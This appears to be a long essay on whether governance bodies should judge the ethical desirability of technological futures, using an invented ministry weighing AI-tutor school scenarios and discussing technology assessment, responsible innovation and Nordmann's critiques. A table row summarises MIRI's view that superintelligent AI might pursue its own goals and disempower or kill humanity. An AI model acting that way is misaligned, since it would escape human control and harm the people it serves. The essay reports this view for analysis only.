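# Judging technological futures by ethical desirability in governance

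## Possible, feasible and desirable futures

Governments, research funders and advisory bodies use scenarios to think about what a new technology could bring. A scenario is a structured description of a possible future state of society and technology, meant to aid thinking rather than to forecast. Much of this work deals with what could happen and how likely it is. Philosophers, futures researchers and technology assessors disagree about whether public bodies should also judge how good each future would be, and how they could do so competently.

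Consider an invented education ministry that is comparing three futures for 2036. In X, AI tutors have replaced most classroom teaching. In Y, teachers still run the classroom and work with AI assistants. In Z, the state has banned AI in schools, and families who can pay for it use it privately. The officials start to argue. One of them thinks parents would never accept X. Another doubts that the ministry could find enough trained teachers for Y, and a colleague answers that Z would be unfair to poor children. All of them may be right, because they are answering different questions. People often run four such questions together:

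- Plausibility: whether a scenario holds together and could credibly follow from what people know now, without a stated probability.
- Probability: how likely people judge a future to be.
- Feasibility: whether people could bring a future about, given technical, economic and political limits and the effort they might make.
- Ethical desirability: how good a future would be, all morally relevant considerations taken together, however likely it is.

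X is plausible if the software teaches well enough, adults can look after the children while their parents work, and the budget balances. An official can accept all of this and still give X a one in twenty chance of happening by 2036, because school systems change slowly. Z might be the worst of the three and also the most probable, since a legislature can pass a ban after a single scandal and the private market that follows needs no planning. Y might be the best but not feasible in a country that already cannot fill its teaching posts.

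Feasibility and probability are easy to confuse. Perhaps the ministry could retrain every teacher by 2036 if it made that its top priority for ten years. Y would then be feasible, but still improbable if the ministry has no intention of doing so. Conversely, even if employment law prevents the ministry from ever introducing X, enough families might take their children out of school and teach them at home with AI tutors that something close to X arrives anyway. It therefore matters whose powers an official has in mind when calling a future feasible. Evidence that Z is likely gives the ministry a reason to prepare for Z, but doesn't make Z more desirable.

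### Possible, probable and preferable

*Futures Studies* (Inayatullah, 2013) defines its academic field as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures. It describes a shift over some fifty years from predicting the future, to mapping alternatives, to shaping the futures people want. The three-part division goes back to Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, an American research organisation. Amara also proposed three premises for the field, which *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (Voros, 2001) restates: the future is not predetermined, it cannot be predicted, and present choices influence it. Voros defends the first premise with quantum physics, but a ministry does not need that argument, because the third premise is enough to justify debating the choice between X, Y and Z.

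Later writers added classes to Amara's three and drew them as a cone that widens from the present. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) defines possible futures as those that "might" happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet. Plausible futures "could" happen given the current understanding of how the world works, and probable futures are "likely to" happen, usually on the basis of current trends. Each class is a subset of the one before it. Preferable futures, which people think "should" happen, can lie anywhere in the cone.

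All these labels are judgements made at a particular time, and they can change. Voros gives the example of the Moon landing. In 1961 it was a preferred future for President Kennedy, possible but not yet plausible because the knowledge to achieve it did not exist. Engineers created that knowledge during the decade, and the landing became plausible, then probable, and in 1969 a fact. So people who judge a future worth having can, with enough money and work, change how likely it is. Unfortunately, the cone has no separate class for feasibility, which is what the Apollo engineers changed. One success is limited evidence, though, since many governments have failed to achieve things they badly wanted.

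"Preferable" is also a looser word than "desirable". In the older of his two texts, Voros treats preferable futures as what people want to happen and calls them largely emotional; in the later one, he writes of what ought to happen. These can differ. A finance official may want X because it saves on salaries, and a wealthy parent may want Z because it gives one child an advantage. Neither has yet offered a view about ethical desirability, which would have to consider the teachers who lose their posts and the children whose parents cannot pay. People disagree about desirability as well, but they can give reasons that others can examine.

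### Exploring a future and aiming at one

So far, X, Y and Z are exploratory scenarios, written to work out what could happen. A normative scenario describes a future that someone thinks is worth reaching or avoiding. An exploratory scenario can become normative without any change to its text, for example if the minister adopts Y as the goal for 2036 or campaigners circulate Z as a warning. Erich Jantsch made a similar distinction between exploratory and normative forecasting in 1967, and argued that normative forecasting should set goals for technological development, as it had for Apollo.

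*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether their users need to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target already set. Van Notten and colleagues (2003) use a slightly different scheme, which separates the question of whether norms enter into the scenario from whether its authors reason forwards from the present or backwards from the future. They add that hybrids are common in practice. The separation is useful to the ministry, which can explore forwards from today without a goal and still judge where each path ends.

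Backcasting means starting from a desired future and working backwards to the steps that could lead there. John Robinson coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982, building on Amory Lovins's 1970s work on energy policy. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for environment and development problems over 20 to 100 years. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL describes the procedure in *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*. Analysts begin with an ambitious vision for a town, country or region, map the main routes to it, then look for near-term decisions that will keep the goal within reach, such as those on urban layout or the power grid.

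Applied to Y, the reasoning might go like this. If every teacher is to work with an AI assistant in 2036, the last of them must finish training by about 2034. The training colleges then need a syllabus by 2030, and the ministry has to settle who controls pupils' data before it signs its first large contract, perhaps in 2028. The dates are made up, but a gap in such a chain, such as a lack of money for the colleges, is evidence about feasibility. Guidance from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends backcasting when officials do not know how to reach the future they want or whether they can. It also advises them to explore a range of futures first, since otherwise the desired one may simply extend the present, and it warns that people stay prone to optimism even when they reason backwards.

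Backcasting assumes that its end point is desirable, so it cannot test that assumption. A competent team could backcast from an undesirable future as easily as from a desirable one.

Even accurate forecasting would not fill that gap, and AI forecasting has a poor record. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the available methods, including novels, expert surveys and role-play, and finds none that reliably predicts where the technology will go. Avin still recommends using them, on the modest grounds that they reduce surprise and give people a common language for discussing which futures to aim for or avoid. This assumes that someone will judge which futures are desirable.

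### The Collingridge dilemma

The ministry also has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

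Before the ministry buys anything, it can set whatever terms it likes for AI tutors, but no child has yet spent ten years with one. By 2036, researchers would know a good deal about how children taught by AI tutors turned out, but under X, many classrooms would have closed, experienced teachers would have found other work, and the ministry would depend on the tutors' supplier.

Genus and Stirling point out that writers on innovation policy cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which concerned how to respond to it. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, favour technologies whose performance is insensitive to error, and prefer choices they could later correct. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one that depends on a few very large, specialised and expensive ones. The ministry might therefore try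 AI tutors in a few districts, buy from more than one supplier and continue training teachers.

This is good advice, and it limits the damage from a mistake, but it leaves open what would count as a mistake. If pupils in the trial districts read better and talk to one another less, somebody still has to decide whether the trial succeeded. Collingridge refers to harmful consequences, but some effects of a new kind of schooling may be hard to classify as harms or benefits.

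### From value-free assessment to responsible innovation

Public bodies first tried to organise this kind of thinking as technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's consequences to inform public decision-makers. It began in the United States in the mid-1960s. In the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Congress declared it essential to anticipate the consequences of technology and consider them in public policy, according to the text in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. The Act created the office to secure "competent, unbiased information" about the physical, biological, economic, social and political effects of technology, according to the U.S. Code (2001). Congress closed the office in 1995, but by then it had become a model for many later parliamentary units, as *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* notes.

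In the early approach, experts forecast a technology's likely effects and weighed costs against benefits. Urueña (2022) writes in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* that it aimed to give policymakers "objective" and "value-free" information. It concentrated on what the literature calls hard impacts, such as risks to health or the environment, and had less to offer on soft ones, such as changes in culture or power relations. Applied to the three school scenarios, it would produce figures for test scores and salaries but have much more trouble accounting for what children lose when no adult at school knows them well.

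Scholars came to reject the claim that technology assessment is value-free. *Ethics in Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the practice inherently value-laden because its purpose is to respond to ethical and political demands. Delvenne and Parotte (2018), in *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, go further and urge assessors to make their political identities explicit. The first claim is hard to deny, since analysts have to decide which effects to count. This does not mean they should take sides on the result. Germany's parliamentary technology assessment office, after more than thirty years, still keeps its scientific mandate clearly separate from the political one.

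Practice changed along with the theory. Participatory technology assessment brought in citizens and interest groups through methods such as consensus conferences and scenario workshops. Constructive technology assessment, which emerged in the Netherlands in the mid-1980s, moved assessment into the design process, so that assessors could influence a product before it reached the market. In the early 2000s, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, which would place social scientists alongside researchers from the outset.

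Urueña places two broader frameworks at the end of this line. Anticipatory governance, which dates from about 2008, uses foresight and public engagement to steer a technology while people can still change it. Its early testing ground was nanotechnology, at an Arizona State University centre funded by the US National Science Foundation. Responsible innovation, which dates from about 2011, aims to steer research towards ethically acceptable and socially desirable ends, with the public taking part. *Responsible research and innovation* attributes the rise of responsible innovation partly to continuing worry about the Collingridge dilemma.

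Desirability thus entered the official vocabulary without a standard for judging it. Both frameworks, Urueña explains, define responsibility by procedure and leave the substantive values to emerge from open deliberation. A ministry that followed them would know to consult widely, examine its own assumptions and stay ready to change course, but not whether Y is better than X, or why. Genus and Stirling also warn that institutions can end up focusing more on how to carry out an innovation they already favour than on which one to choose. They note that European Union policy, which made responsible innovation a theme of its research funding, tends to treat innovation of any kind as good.

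### Governance institutions and four positions

Here, a governance institution is a body that uses public authority or public money to influence how a technology develops, or that formally advises those who do. Such institutions include ministries, legislatures and their assessment offices, regulators, research funders and national advisory councils. A company that builds AI tutors is not one, although its decisions may influence the schools of 2036 more than any council's. Governance institutions differ greatly in their powers. A ministry can order Y, a funder can only make it easier to develop, and an advisory council can only recommend it.

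There are four main positions on how such institutions should treat desirability. The first is that they should openly state how good they think each future would be and why, alongside its likelihood and feasibility. Sceptics hold that nobody today can competently judge an imagined future, and that institutions should focus on present technology and problems. Others think the state should prevent harm and protect rights, and leave ideas of a good future to citizens. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate society, which he calls viatopia, that can still choose its course and is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

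## The case for judging the desirability of technological futures

Three arguments support the view that public bodies should openly judge how good a technological future would be. They come from writers in science studies, engineering and European research policy, though some of these writers would reject the conclusion.

### Governments already judge, but silently

The first argument has three premises:

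1. Any detailed vision of a technological future contains judgements about what is good.
2. Governments rely on such visions when they decide what to fund and how to regulate.
3. Governments should state the judgements behind their spending and their laws, so that people can dispute them.

If these are true, a ministry that funds the training for one school scenario should say why it thinks that future is worth having.

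Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering (acatech) fully accepts the first premise. In *Technology Futures*, it states that no technology future is objective, because all of them contain assumptions and value judgements. It wants people who write them, particularly those who advise governments, to disclose the values and interests involved, and it considers evaluating such futures a task for public authorities. The philosopher Armin Grunwald led the working group, which met from 2010 to 2012, according to *New publication* (2012), a notice from the Karlsruhe technology assessment institute ITAS.

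Values affect how people describe scenarios, as well as how they rank them. In scenario Z, the ban on AI in schools, a version that follows a family with a private AI tutor will read as a story about choice. A version that follows a family without one will read as a story about unfairness, though both can be accurate.

The second premise owes most to Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies at Harvard. She calls the visions that matter politically "sociotechnical imaginaries". Her 2015 definition, quoted in *Shaping the future* by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, is "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people think science and technology can help them attain. A vision therefore counts only if many people share it, institutions build it into their routines, and officials keep repeating it in public.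 According to the Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, policymakers use such visions to justify new investments. The programme, in a passage quoted by the STEPS Centre, describes them as both "the ends of policy" and "instruments of legitimation".

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) examined the original case, nuclear power, by comparing the United States with South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and needed "containment". In South Korea, the dominant vision was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practice. The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. Both governments could learn the same facts about the accidents, so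 something else must explain the difference. Jasanoff and Kim's explanation, that the two states held different visions of nuclear power, is plausible. But the countries also differed in wealth and political system, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate these influences.

### Three visions of AI and the rules that follow

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies Jasanoff's concept to AI by examining one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, published *The Problem* in 2025. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023 for those who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms AI already does, set out its research philosophy in 2022.

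Oldenburg and Papyshev use discourse analysis, a close reading for the assumptions behind a text. For all three, they ask what the future society would look like, who wins and loses, which values count, whether AI continues earlier technological progress or breaks with it, and how much power people have to change its course. The table summarises their reading.

| | Future in view | Who should steer | Rules that follow |
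|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligent AI pursues its own goals and disempowers or kills humanity | Governments acting together | An international halt or strict limits, with a global "off switch" |
| Andreessen | Growth in intelligence and energy brings abundance | Entrepreneurs and markets | As little regulation as possible |
| DAIR | Technology serves marginalised communities, which help to create it | The communities that the technology affects | Paid community participation in research, and a right to refuse harmful systems |

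Suppose a company announces that it can build a much more capable model within a year. All three camps could believe the announcement and still want different laws. MIRI would want to stop the company. Andreessen, who believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", would want the state not to interfere. DAIR would ask which community needs the model and whether anyone had consulted that community.

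DAIR is also prepared to refuse systems that are technically feasible. Its researchers hold that community needs, rather than market demand or technical possibility, should guide progress in science and technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev call DAIR the only one of the three to centre on refusal. That seems a little too neat, because MIRI also wants companies not to build something they may soon be able to build. For both organisations, feasibility does not settle whether a system should be built, but their reasons differ. MIRI objects to superintelligence because it expects people to lose control of it, whereas DAIR might refuse a system that works exactly as its owners intend, if it serves them at the expense of others.

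Oldenburg and Papyshev's study gives good evidence that different visions of AI lead their holders to recommend different rules, but weaker evidence that any of these visions caused a particular law. They do find similar assumptions in actual policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to trigger regulation, which reflects the assumption that scale is a sign of danger. A later order under President Trump described AI development as a race that the United States had to lead. But Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other channel. Their sample is also small, with only one text per camp.

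Oldenburg and Papyshev object that each of the three camps treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They would rather have governments learn from the observed effects of AI, and they do not conclude that governments should judge imagined futures. Someone can therefore accept the first two premises and look for a different solution.

### Avoiding harm does not choose a direction

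The second argument is that a rule of preventing harm and otherwise staying neutral can't settle every choice, even for a government that has disclosed all its values. Once officials have excluded every option that harms people or violates their rights, several usually remain. Those can differ greatly in how much good they do, and there isn't enough public money to fund them all. To choose among them, officials need a reason that includes some view of which results are more worth having.

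Y could take two forms. In one, the AI assistants take over marking and paperwork, and teachers spend the time saved with struggling pupils. In the other, the assistants drill classes for examinations. Both could pass every test of safety and privacy, so if the ministry can develop only one, it cannot use a list of forbidden harms to choose between them.

René von Schomberg, who worked in the European Commission's research directorate but wrote in a personal capacity, describes an imbalance in official procedures in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013). States test many products for efficacy, quality and safety before companies may sell them, but nobody formally evaluates the benefits in the same way. Governments leave that to the market, on the assumption that people want different things and can choose for themselves.

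This is a reasonable way to decide which headphones people should have. It is less helpful for publicly funded research, where officials commit money long before there are customers. Von Schomberg finds that European policymakers have justified this spending mainly in macroeconomic terms. By one estimate, spending 3% of the EU's GDP on research and development could create 3.7 million jobs and add nearly €800 billion to annual GDP by 2025. He points out that the estimate does not distinguish between the technologies that would result, so it might help a finance minister decide how much to spend on research, but not what the research should be for.

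Bioethicists have also concentrated too often on regulation and neglected the question of which ends to pursue, according to Selin and colleagues (2023), writing in *BMC Medical Ethics* about human genome editing. That question includes opportunity costs, meaning what else the same money and talent could have achieved. Their paper quotes the bioethicist Ari Schick, who objects that bioethicists ask what to do with the technologies we have, but not "what technologies we should have and why".

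Their own project shows how easily the question of desirability can be dropped. After interviewing 30 experts, they held a two-day workshop. As an icebreaker, participants designed an ideal state of genome editing for 2040, an exercise meant to bring out the difference between an ideal future and an uncertain one. The group then built four scenarios that were supposed to be plausible, whether or not anyone found them desirable. That is a defensible way to explore the future, but the method made no further use of the ideal futures.

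Von Schomberg's best example is genetically modified food. When Monsanto's modified soya reached the port of Rotterdam in 1996, European regulation dealt only with safety, not with wider environmental, social and agricultural questions. Campaigners felt they had little influence over the technology's direction and opposed it outright. National governments contradicted one another, and by 1998 Europe had a de facto moratorium. In 2012 BASF decided not to market a modified potato in Europe, although it had obtained permission to grow it two years earlier. Approval on safety grounds had not settled the wider questions. An earlier debate about what kind of farming Europe wanted might have produced a better result, or it might have started the same fight sooner. The only evidence von Schomberg offers for a better result comes from the Netherlands, where later discussions brought some companies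 and officials to agreement.

Von Schomberg's own chapter also contains evidence against the argument. Microsoft designed its Kinect motion sensor for computer games, but surgeons later adapted it for keyhole operations, a use Microsoft had not foreseen. Around the same time, Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the US Congress, ran a website where citizens could vote to cut federal programmes, and complained that public money had gone to research on video games. A panel judging such research by its apparent purpose might well have agreed with him. So judgements of worth are likely to be more reliable for broad aims, such as better surgery or more time with teachers, than for single products whose uses will change. The European Union's "grand challenges" for research, which include public health, climate change and ageing societies, are broad aims of this kind.

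### Deciding before the facts are complete

The third argument combines the Collingridge dilemma with the premise that early decisions favour some futures over others, whether or not anyone intends them to. A government that waits for complete evidence before judging which futures are desirable will therefore judge too late to guide those decisions.

Options close partly because late changes to a technology are expensive. Von Schomberg describes a Dutch project to create a national system for electronic patient records. Its designers concentrated on the technology and turned to privacy only very late, when it was hard to settle who owned the data and who was responsible for mistakes. The Dutch senate voted the system down in 2011, after the project had taken 15 years and €300 million. He also quotes a Nokia manager's estimate that correcting a service in operation typically costs a thousand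 times as much as correcting it during design.

Airport body scanners followed a similar course. European officials agreed on them in technical committees, and opposition arose only afterwards. In 2011 the European Parliament approved the scanners on condition that passengers could decline them, that they showed only a representation of the body, and that nobody stored the results. In von Schomberg's view, officials could have foreseen these conditions much earlier.

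These cases are good evidence for judging early, but weaker evidence for judging desirability. Both involved privacy, which is a right, so a government that cared only about harms and rights would have had the same reason to act sooner. The argument needs cases in which early choices close off something valuable without violating anyone's rights. Scenario X could be one. If the ministry shuts its training colleges because AI tutors are cheaper, a later government that prefers human teachers may have nobody to train them.

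Promises can also limit later choices. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive in their national strategies. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions reinforce themselves because they create pressure to earn returns on investments and fulfil promises. A minister who has promised the best AI schools in the world will find it awkward to announce that the trials went badly, even if no contract prevents it.

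Even if governments keep their options open, as Collingridge advised, they would need at least a rough view of which futures might be worth having. Keeping options open also costs money. The ministry would have to run colleges it may not need and pay several suppliers where one would do. It could not preserve every possible school system, so it would have to decide which options deserve the expense.

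However, the argument shows only that a judgement has to come early to make a difference, not that anyone can judge well so early. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, among others, doubts that anyone can. The argument's defenders can reply that the ministry will know just as little when it signs or refuses the contract, whether or not it discusses desirability. They can also treat the early judgement as provisional and revise it as evidence comes in.

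### What responsible innovation judges

Responsible innovation is the best-known attempt to turn these arguments into a programme. Von Schomberg defines it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another. They aim for the "(ethical) acceptability, sustainability and societal desirability" of both the innovation process and its products, so that new technology fits properly into society.

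He gives each of the three criteria a specific meaning in the EU:

- *Ethical acceptability* means that a product complies with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its safety standards.
- *Sustainability* means that it contributes to sustainable development in its economic, social and environmental dimensions.
- *Societal desirability* means that it serves more specific goals in the Treaty on the European Union, such as quality of life, social justice and equality between women and men.

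The acceptability test mostly sets a minimum, and someone who wanted the state only to prevent harm and protect rights could endorse it. The sustainability and desirability tests go further because they concern what a technology contributes, which requires judging ends.

Von Schomberg takes his goals for research policy from a treaty because he thinks modern societies contain too many competing ideas of the good life to agree on one. The treaty's goals already have democratic approval, so research policy would only have to apply existing principles consistently. This is a clever answer to the worry that officials would impose their private tastes, but it makes his "desirability" narrower than ethical desirability. A future could meet every goal in the treaty and still be bad for people or animals that the treaty hardly mentions. The goals can also conflict. They include a highly competitive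 economy, which might favour cheap AI tutors, and social cohesion, which might favour teachers. The treaty gives them no weights, and critics of the programme find its central terms vague.

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, offer a different kind of guide. They developed it partly through work on a UK-funded research project in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It has four dimensions, and British research funders have since taken up the vocabulary of responsible innovation. For the education ministry, they might work like this:

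- *Anticipation*: officials ask what could follow from AI tutors, including effects that nobody intends.
- *Reflexivity*: they examine their own assumptions, such as the belief that higher test scores mean better schooling.
- *Inclusion*: they bring in parents, pupils and teachers while the plans are still open.
- *Responsiveness*: they change course when they learn something that calls for it.

Anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness all lack a standard for judging goals. Anticipation identifies possible consequences without ranking them. Reflexivity can reveal that officials have been assuming a goal, and inclusion can bring other goals into the discussion, but neither establishes which goal is better. Responsiveness comes closest, since officials who change direction must have some idea of what would be an improvement, but they have to get that idea from elsewhere, perhaps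 from the people they consulted.

Von Schomberg's criteria could fill that gap, but they need to be used with the four dimensions, because officials using the criteria alone could tick off treaty goals without consulting any teachers.

### Whether official judgements would be better

Even if governments judge futures without saying so, and have to choose early, official judgements would not necessarily be an improvement. Unofficial visions at least compete with one another, and neither MIRI nor DAIR can write its own into law. A ministry that declares a future desirable can back it with a budget and a legal department, and may come to treat people who want something else as an obstacle.

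This danger has arisen in South Korea's nuclear policy. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* examines Buan, a rural town in the south-west where residents fought over a planned nuclear waste repository between 2003 and 2005. The study compares the accounts of nuclear experts, environmental activists and residents on both sides. It finds that nuclear policymaking alienated local people and marginalised their visions of the future. A nationally shared idea of the good society had narrowed the futures that policymakers would consider. This happened even though the state was open about its enthusiasm for nuclear power, so announcing a vision is not enough to prevent such narrowing.

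People can challenge an open judgement more easily than a silent one. The ministry might publish a statement preferring Y to X because it values pupils' relationships with adults more than the savings on salaries. A parent could then object to the weighting, a researcher could produce evidence that pupils do form such relationships outside school, and an opposition party could promise to reverse the decision. If the ministry publishes only a budget line for teacher training, its critics first have to guess its reasons. This is also why acatech wants people who write technology futures to disclose their values.

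The reply makes a convincing case for disclosure. It supports an official verdict only if officials publish their reasons and the alternatives they rejected, and give those affected a real chance to change the outcome. Buan's residents lacked that chance. Von Schomberg offers a more encouraging example from Britain, where public dialogues set priorities among six possible uses of nanotechnology in healthcare and helped to shape a call for research proposals.

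Oldenburg and Papyshev would rely on experience instead. They recommend pilot programmes, public records of the harm and good that AI systems do, and regular revision of policy. They acknowledge the objection that such a government might tolerate a discriminatory system because it appeared to work, and answer that public deliberation would supply the missing principles. But participants would still have to judge which observed results were desirable. The remaining disagreement is largely about when to make that judgment. People judging observed results know much more than people judging a scenario, but if the ministry has already closed its training colleges, they will have fewer futures to choose from.

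## The objection that imagined futures cannot be judged today

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt Technical University, began his case against judging imagined futures in *If and Then* (2007). Writers on the ethics of nanotechnology were then debating immortality and mind-reading machines, and Nordmann thought they were reasoning badly and wasting their time. He also raised a deeper objection there, that it is paternalistic for people today to decide what is good for people in the future. In later essays he developed this objection and added one about plausibility. Readers often miss that he also proposed a way to judge imagined worlds despite these objections.

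### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann first objects to arguments that start with a technology that might become possible and end with a consequence that demands attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. It is fair to say, in one of Nordmann's examples, that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder. They leave out the doubt about whether the research will succeed and infer a duty to support it.

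A minister could make the same mistake with scenario X, reasoning that if AI tutors can teach every subject by 2036, most classroom teachers will be redundant, so the ministry should stop training them. A college would then close because of a guess about software.

Growth curves make the slip easier. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let completely immobilised patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. If progress continued at a similar rate, according to the minutes, they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that nobody had shown why this growth should continue. He contrasts the case with global warming, where people made sure the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it.

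He also regards ethical concern as a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which changes patients' movements and moods through electrodes in the brain. In a 2009 passage that Grunwald quotes, he and Arie Rip complained that most nanoethics had become "too futuristic" and that it neglected smaller developments of more ethical importance.

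The fault in reasoning is real, but Nordmann's judgment of which futures were too remote now looks wrong. His examples of "if and then" include the idea that greater machine agency would require changes to criminal law. He also dismissed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Governments now write rules for AI, and lawyers argue about who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Bostrom's inference may still have been weak, since being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to expect it. But an advisory council that had ignored the subject in 2007 because the inference seemed weak would have lost years of useful preparation.

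### Looking ahead and missing the present

Nordmann's *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* extends the criticism from speculative ethicists to official foresight. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock, which surprised policymakers and technology assessors even though the idea was not new. He argues that they expected the latest science to determine the future energy mix and so overlooked what already existed. The education ministry could similarly spend a year on workshops about 2036 and overlook that its pupils were already doing their homework with chatbots.

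This is a useful warning, but Nordmann gives no evidence that looking ahead caused the oversight. The assessors may have looked at the wrong futures. They might have noticed fracking early if they had run a scenario exercise on what cheaper versions of old technologies could do.

Nordmann does want governments to be prepared. He thinks firefighters are right to train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power plant. He recommends the history of technology as a guide because it shows how rarely things turn out as planned. In a published response, *From foresight to hindsight*, Wilsdon supports this emphasis on history and asks what skills and organisational changes policymaking would need.

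Nordmann rejects anticipating the future in what he calls a non-trivial sense, as a different world separated from ours by some new capability such as mind reading. He thinks we have no way of knowing that world. He does think we can prepare for the future in the trivial sense, where it is just a later moment in the world we know, as when scientists project a rise in sea level from present trends.

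The line is hard to draw in practice. Nordmann puts rising seas on one side and catastrophic climate change on the other, although a coastal planner has to think about both. X could be an extension of the present because AI tutors already exist, but a country that had closed most of its classrooms would also be a different world.

### Plausibility squared

Scenario writers often say that they only want plausible futures, not certain ones. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, argues that they cannot reliably judge plausibility either. He arranges the relevant terms as a series of increasingly strict tests:

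- A perpetual-motion machine is logically possible but breaks the laws of physics.
- A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan is physically possible, but nobody could build it.
- A hydrogen economy is technically possible, but not feasible while producing hydrogen takes more energy than people can get from it.
- Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once ran them, but not plausible today.

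On this account, a plausible event is one that is feasible and would not greatly surprise us. Other writers use the word differently, and *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) finds no consensus on what it means to call a scenario plausible.

These tests work within any single world, including an invented one, which is why readers can complain that a science fiction plot makes no sense. Judging becomes harder when someone presents the invented world as our future, because we must then judge both whether an event is plausible in that world and whether that world is a plausible successor to ours. Nordmann calls this plausibility squared. In a world with mind reading, it is plausible that police would arrest people before they committed a crime, but the world itself is implausible. Conversely, a climate catastrophe is plausible, but he thinks it implausible that people would respond by hanging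 huge mirrors between the Earth and the sun.

An official could combine the two judgements if they were probabilities. If X has one chance in ten of happening, and there is one chance in two that under X children would make their friends in neighbourhood clubs, the chance of both is one in twenty. Judgements of plausibility have no numbers to multiply, and Nordmann knows of no index that would combine them.

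His argument gives officials good reason to trust a scenario less the more assumptions it makes. They can still reason about such scenarios, since people work through chains of conditions whenever they plan anything complicated. His argument also applies mainly to predicting what would happen, rather than judging whether it would be good. The ministry may be quite unsure whether X would make children lonely and still be certain that loneliness is bad for them.

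### When values change along with technology

The paternalism objection would remain even if forecasts were perfect. Nordmann argues that by the time a transformative technology is part of everyday life, the people who use it will have changed, and they will judge it from within lives it has helped to shape. If we judge it by the values we want to preserve, we are being paternalistic towards them. We also cannot adopt their point of view, because we cannot imagine ourselves as having become different people.

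Technomoral change is a change in people's moral views caused by living with a technology. For example, the contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, made it much easier for women to have sex without becoming pregnant, and this removed one practical reason for condemning sex outside marriage. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) notes that people in Western countries have attached far less moral importance to chastity since the sexual revolution of that decade. Changes in laws, women's work and religious habits also contributed. An ethics panel that met in 1955 might well have counted the decline of chastity as a serious harm of the pill, but many of the people who later lived through that decline did not think they had lost anything.

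In 2010, Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding tried to deal with this by including moral change in the scenario. In their technomoral scenarios, a technology and people's moral views influence each other over time. Their example concerned medical experiments on human beings and developments in bionanotechnology.

A technomoral scenario about AI tutors might begin with today's belief that children need teachers who know them. When the tutors arrive, parents argue about whether a machine that patiently explains fractions at midnight is caring for a child. Twenty years later, most people might think that every child has a right to such a tutor and that leaving thirty children to one tired adult was neglect. Another scenario might end with parents demanding human teachers as a matter of dignity. The method calls for a range of endings because nobody can predict which one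 will occur.

Writers could invent these endings without limit. The philosopher John Danaher, who proposes a systematic study of how values might change, gives the example of a world that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Governments should not plan for such a world just because it is conceivable. Hopster therefore wants scenarios to include only realistic possibilities. A change in values must be compatible with what we know, and there must be some positive reason to think it could happen, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. Hopster would still allow scenarios to include values that people don't yet recognise. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, so a fixed list of values drawn up in 1900 would have left it out.

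Hopster adds that when the aim is to guide decisions, people should look first for the changes that would do the most harm. Climate policy is the model for this approach. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it highly unlikely that the Atlantic Gulf Stream would overturn this century, but Hopster would probably still count this as a realistic possibility with serious risks. For the ministry, a comparable risk might be that children whose tutors record everything they do stop caring about privacy. Hopster advises engineers to make designs adaptable, so that people can limit the damage if values change in a harmful way.

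These rules help officials decide which changes to consider, but the charge of paternalism remains, because anyone who says it would be harmful for people to stop caring about privacy is already judging that change by present values.

### Taking the word "future" out

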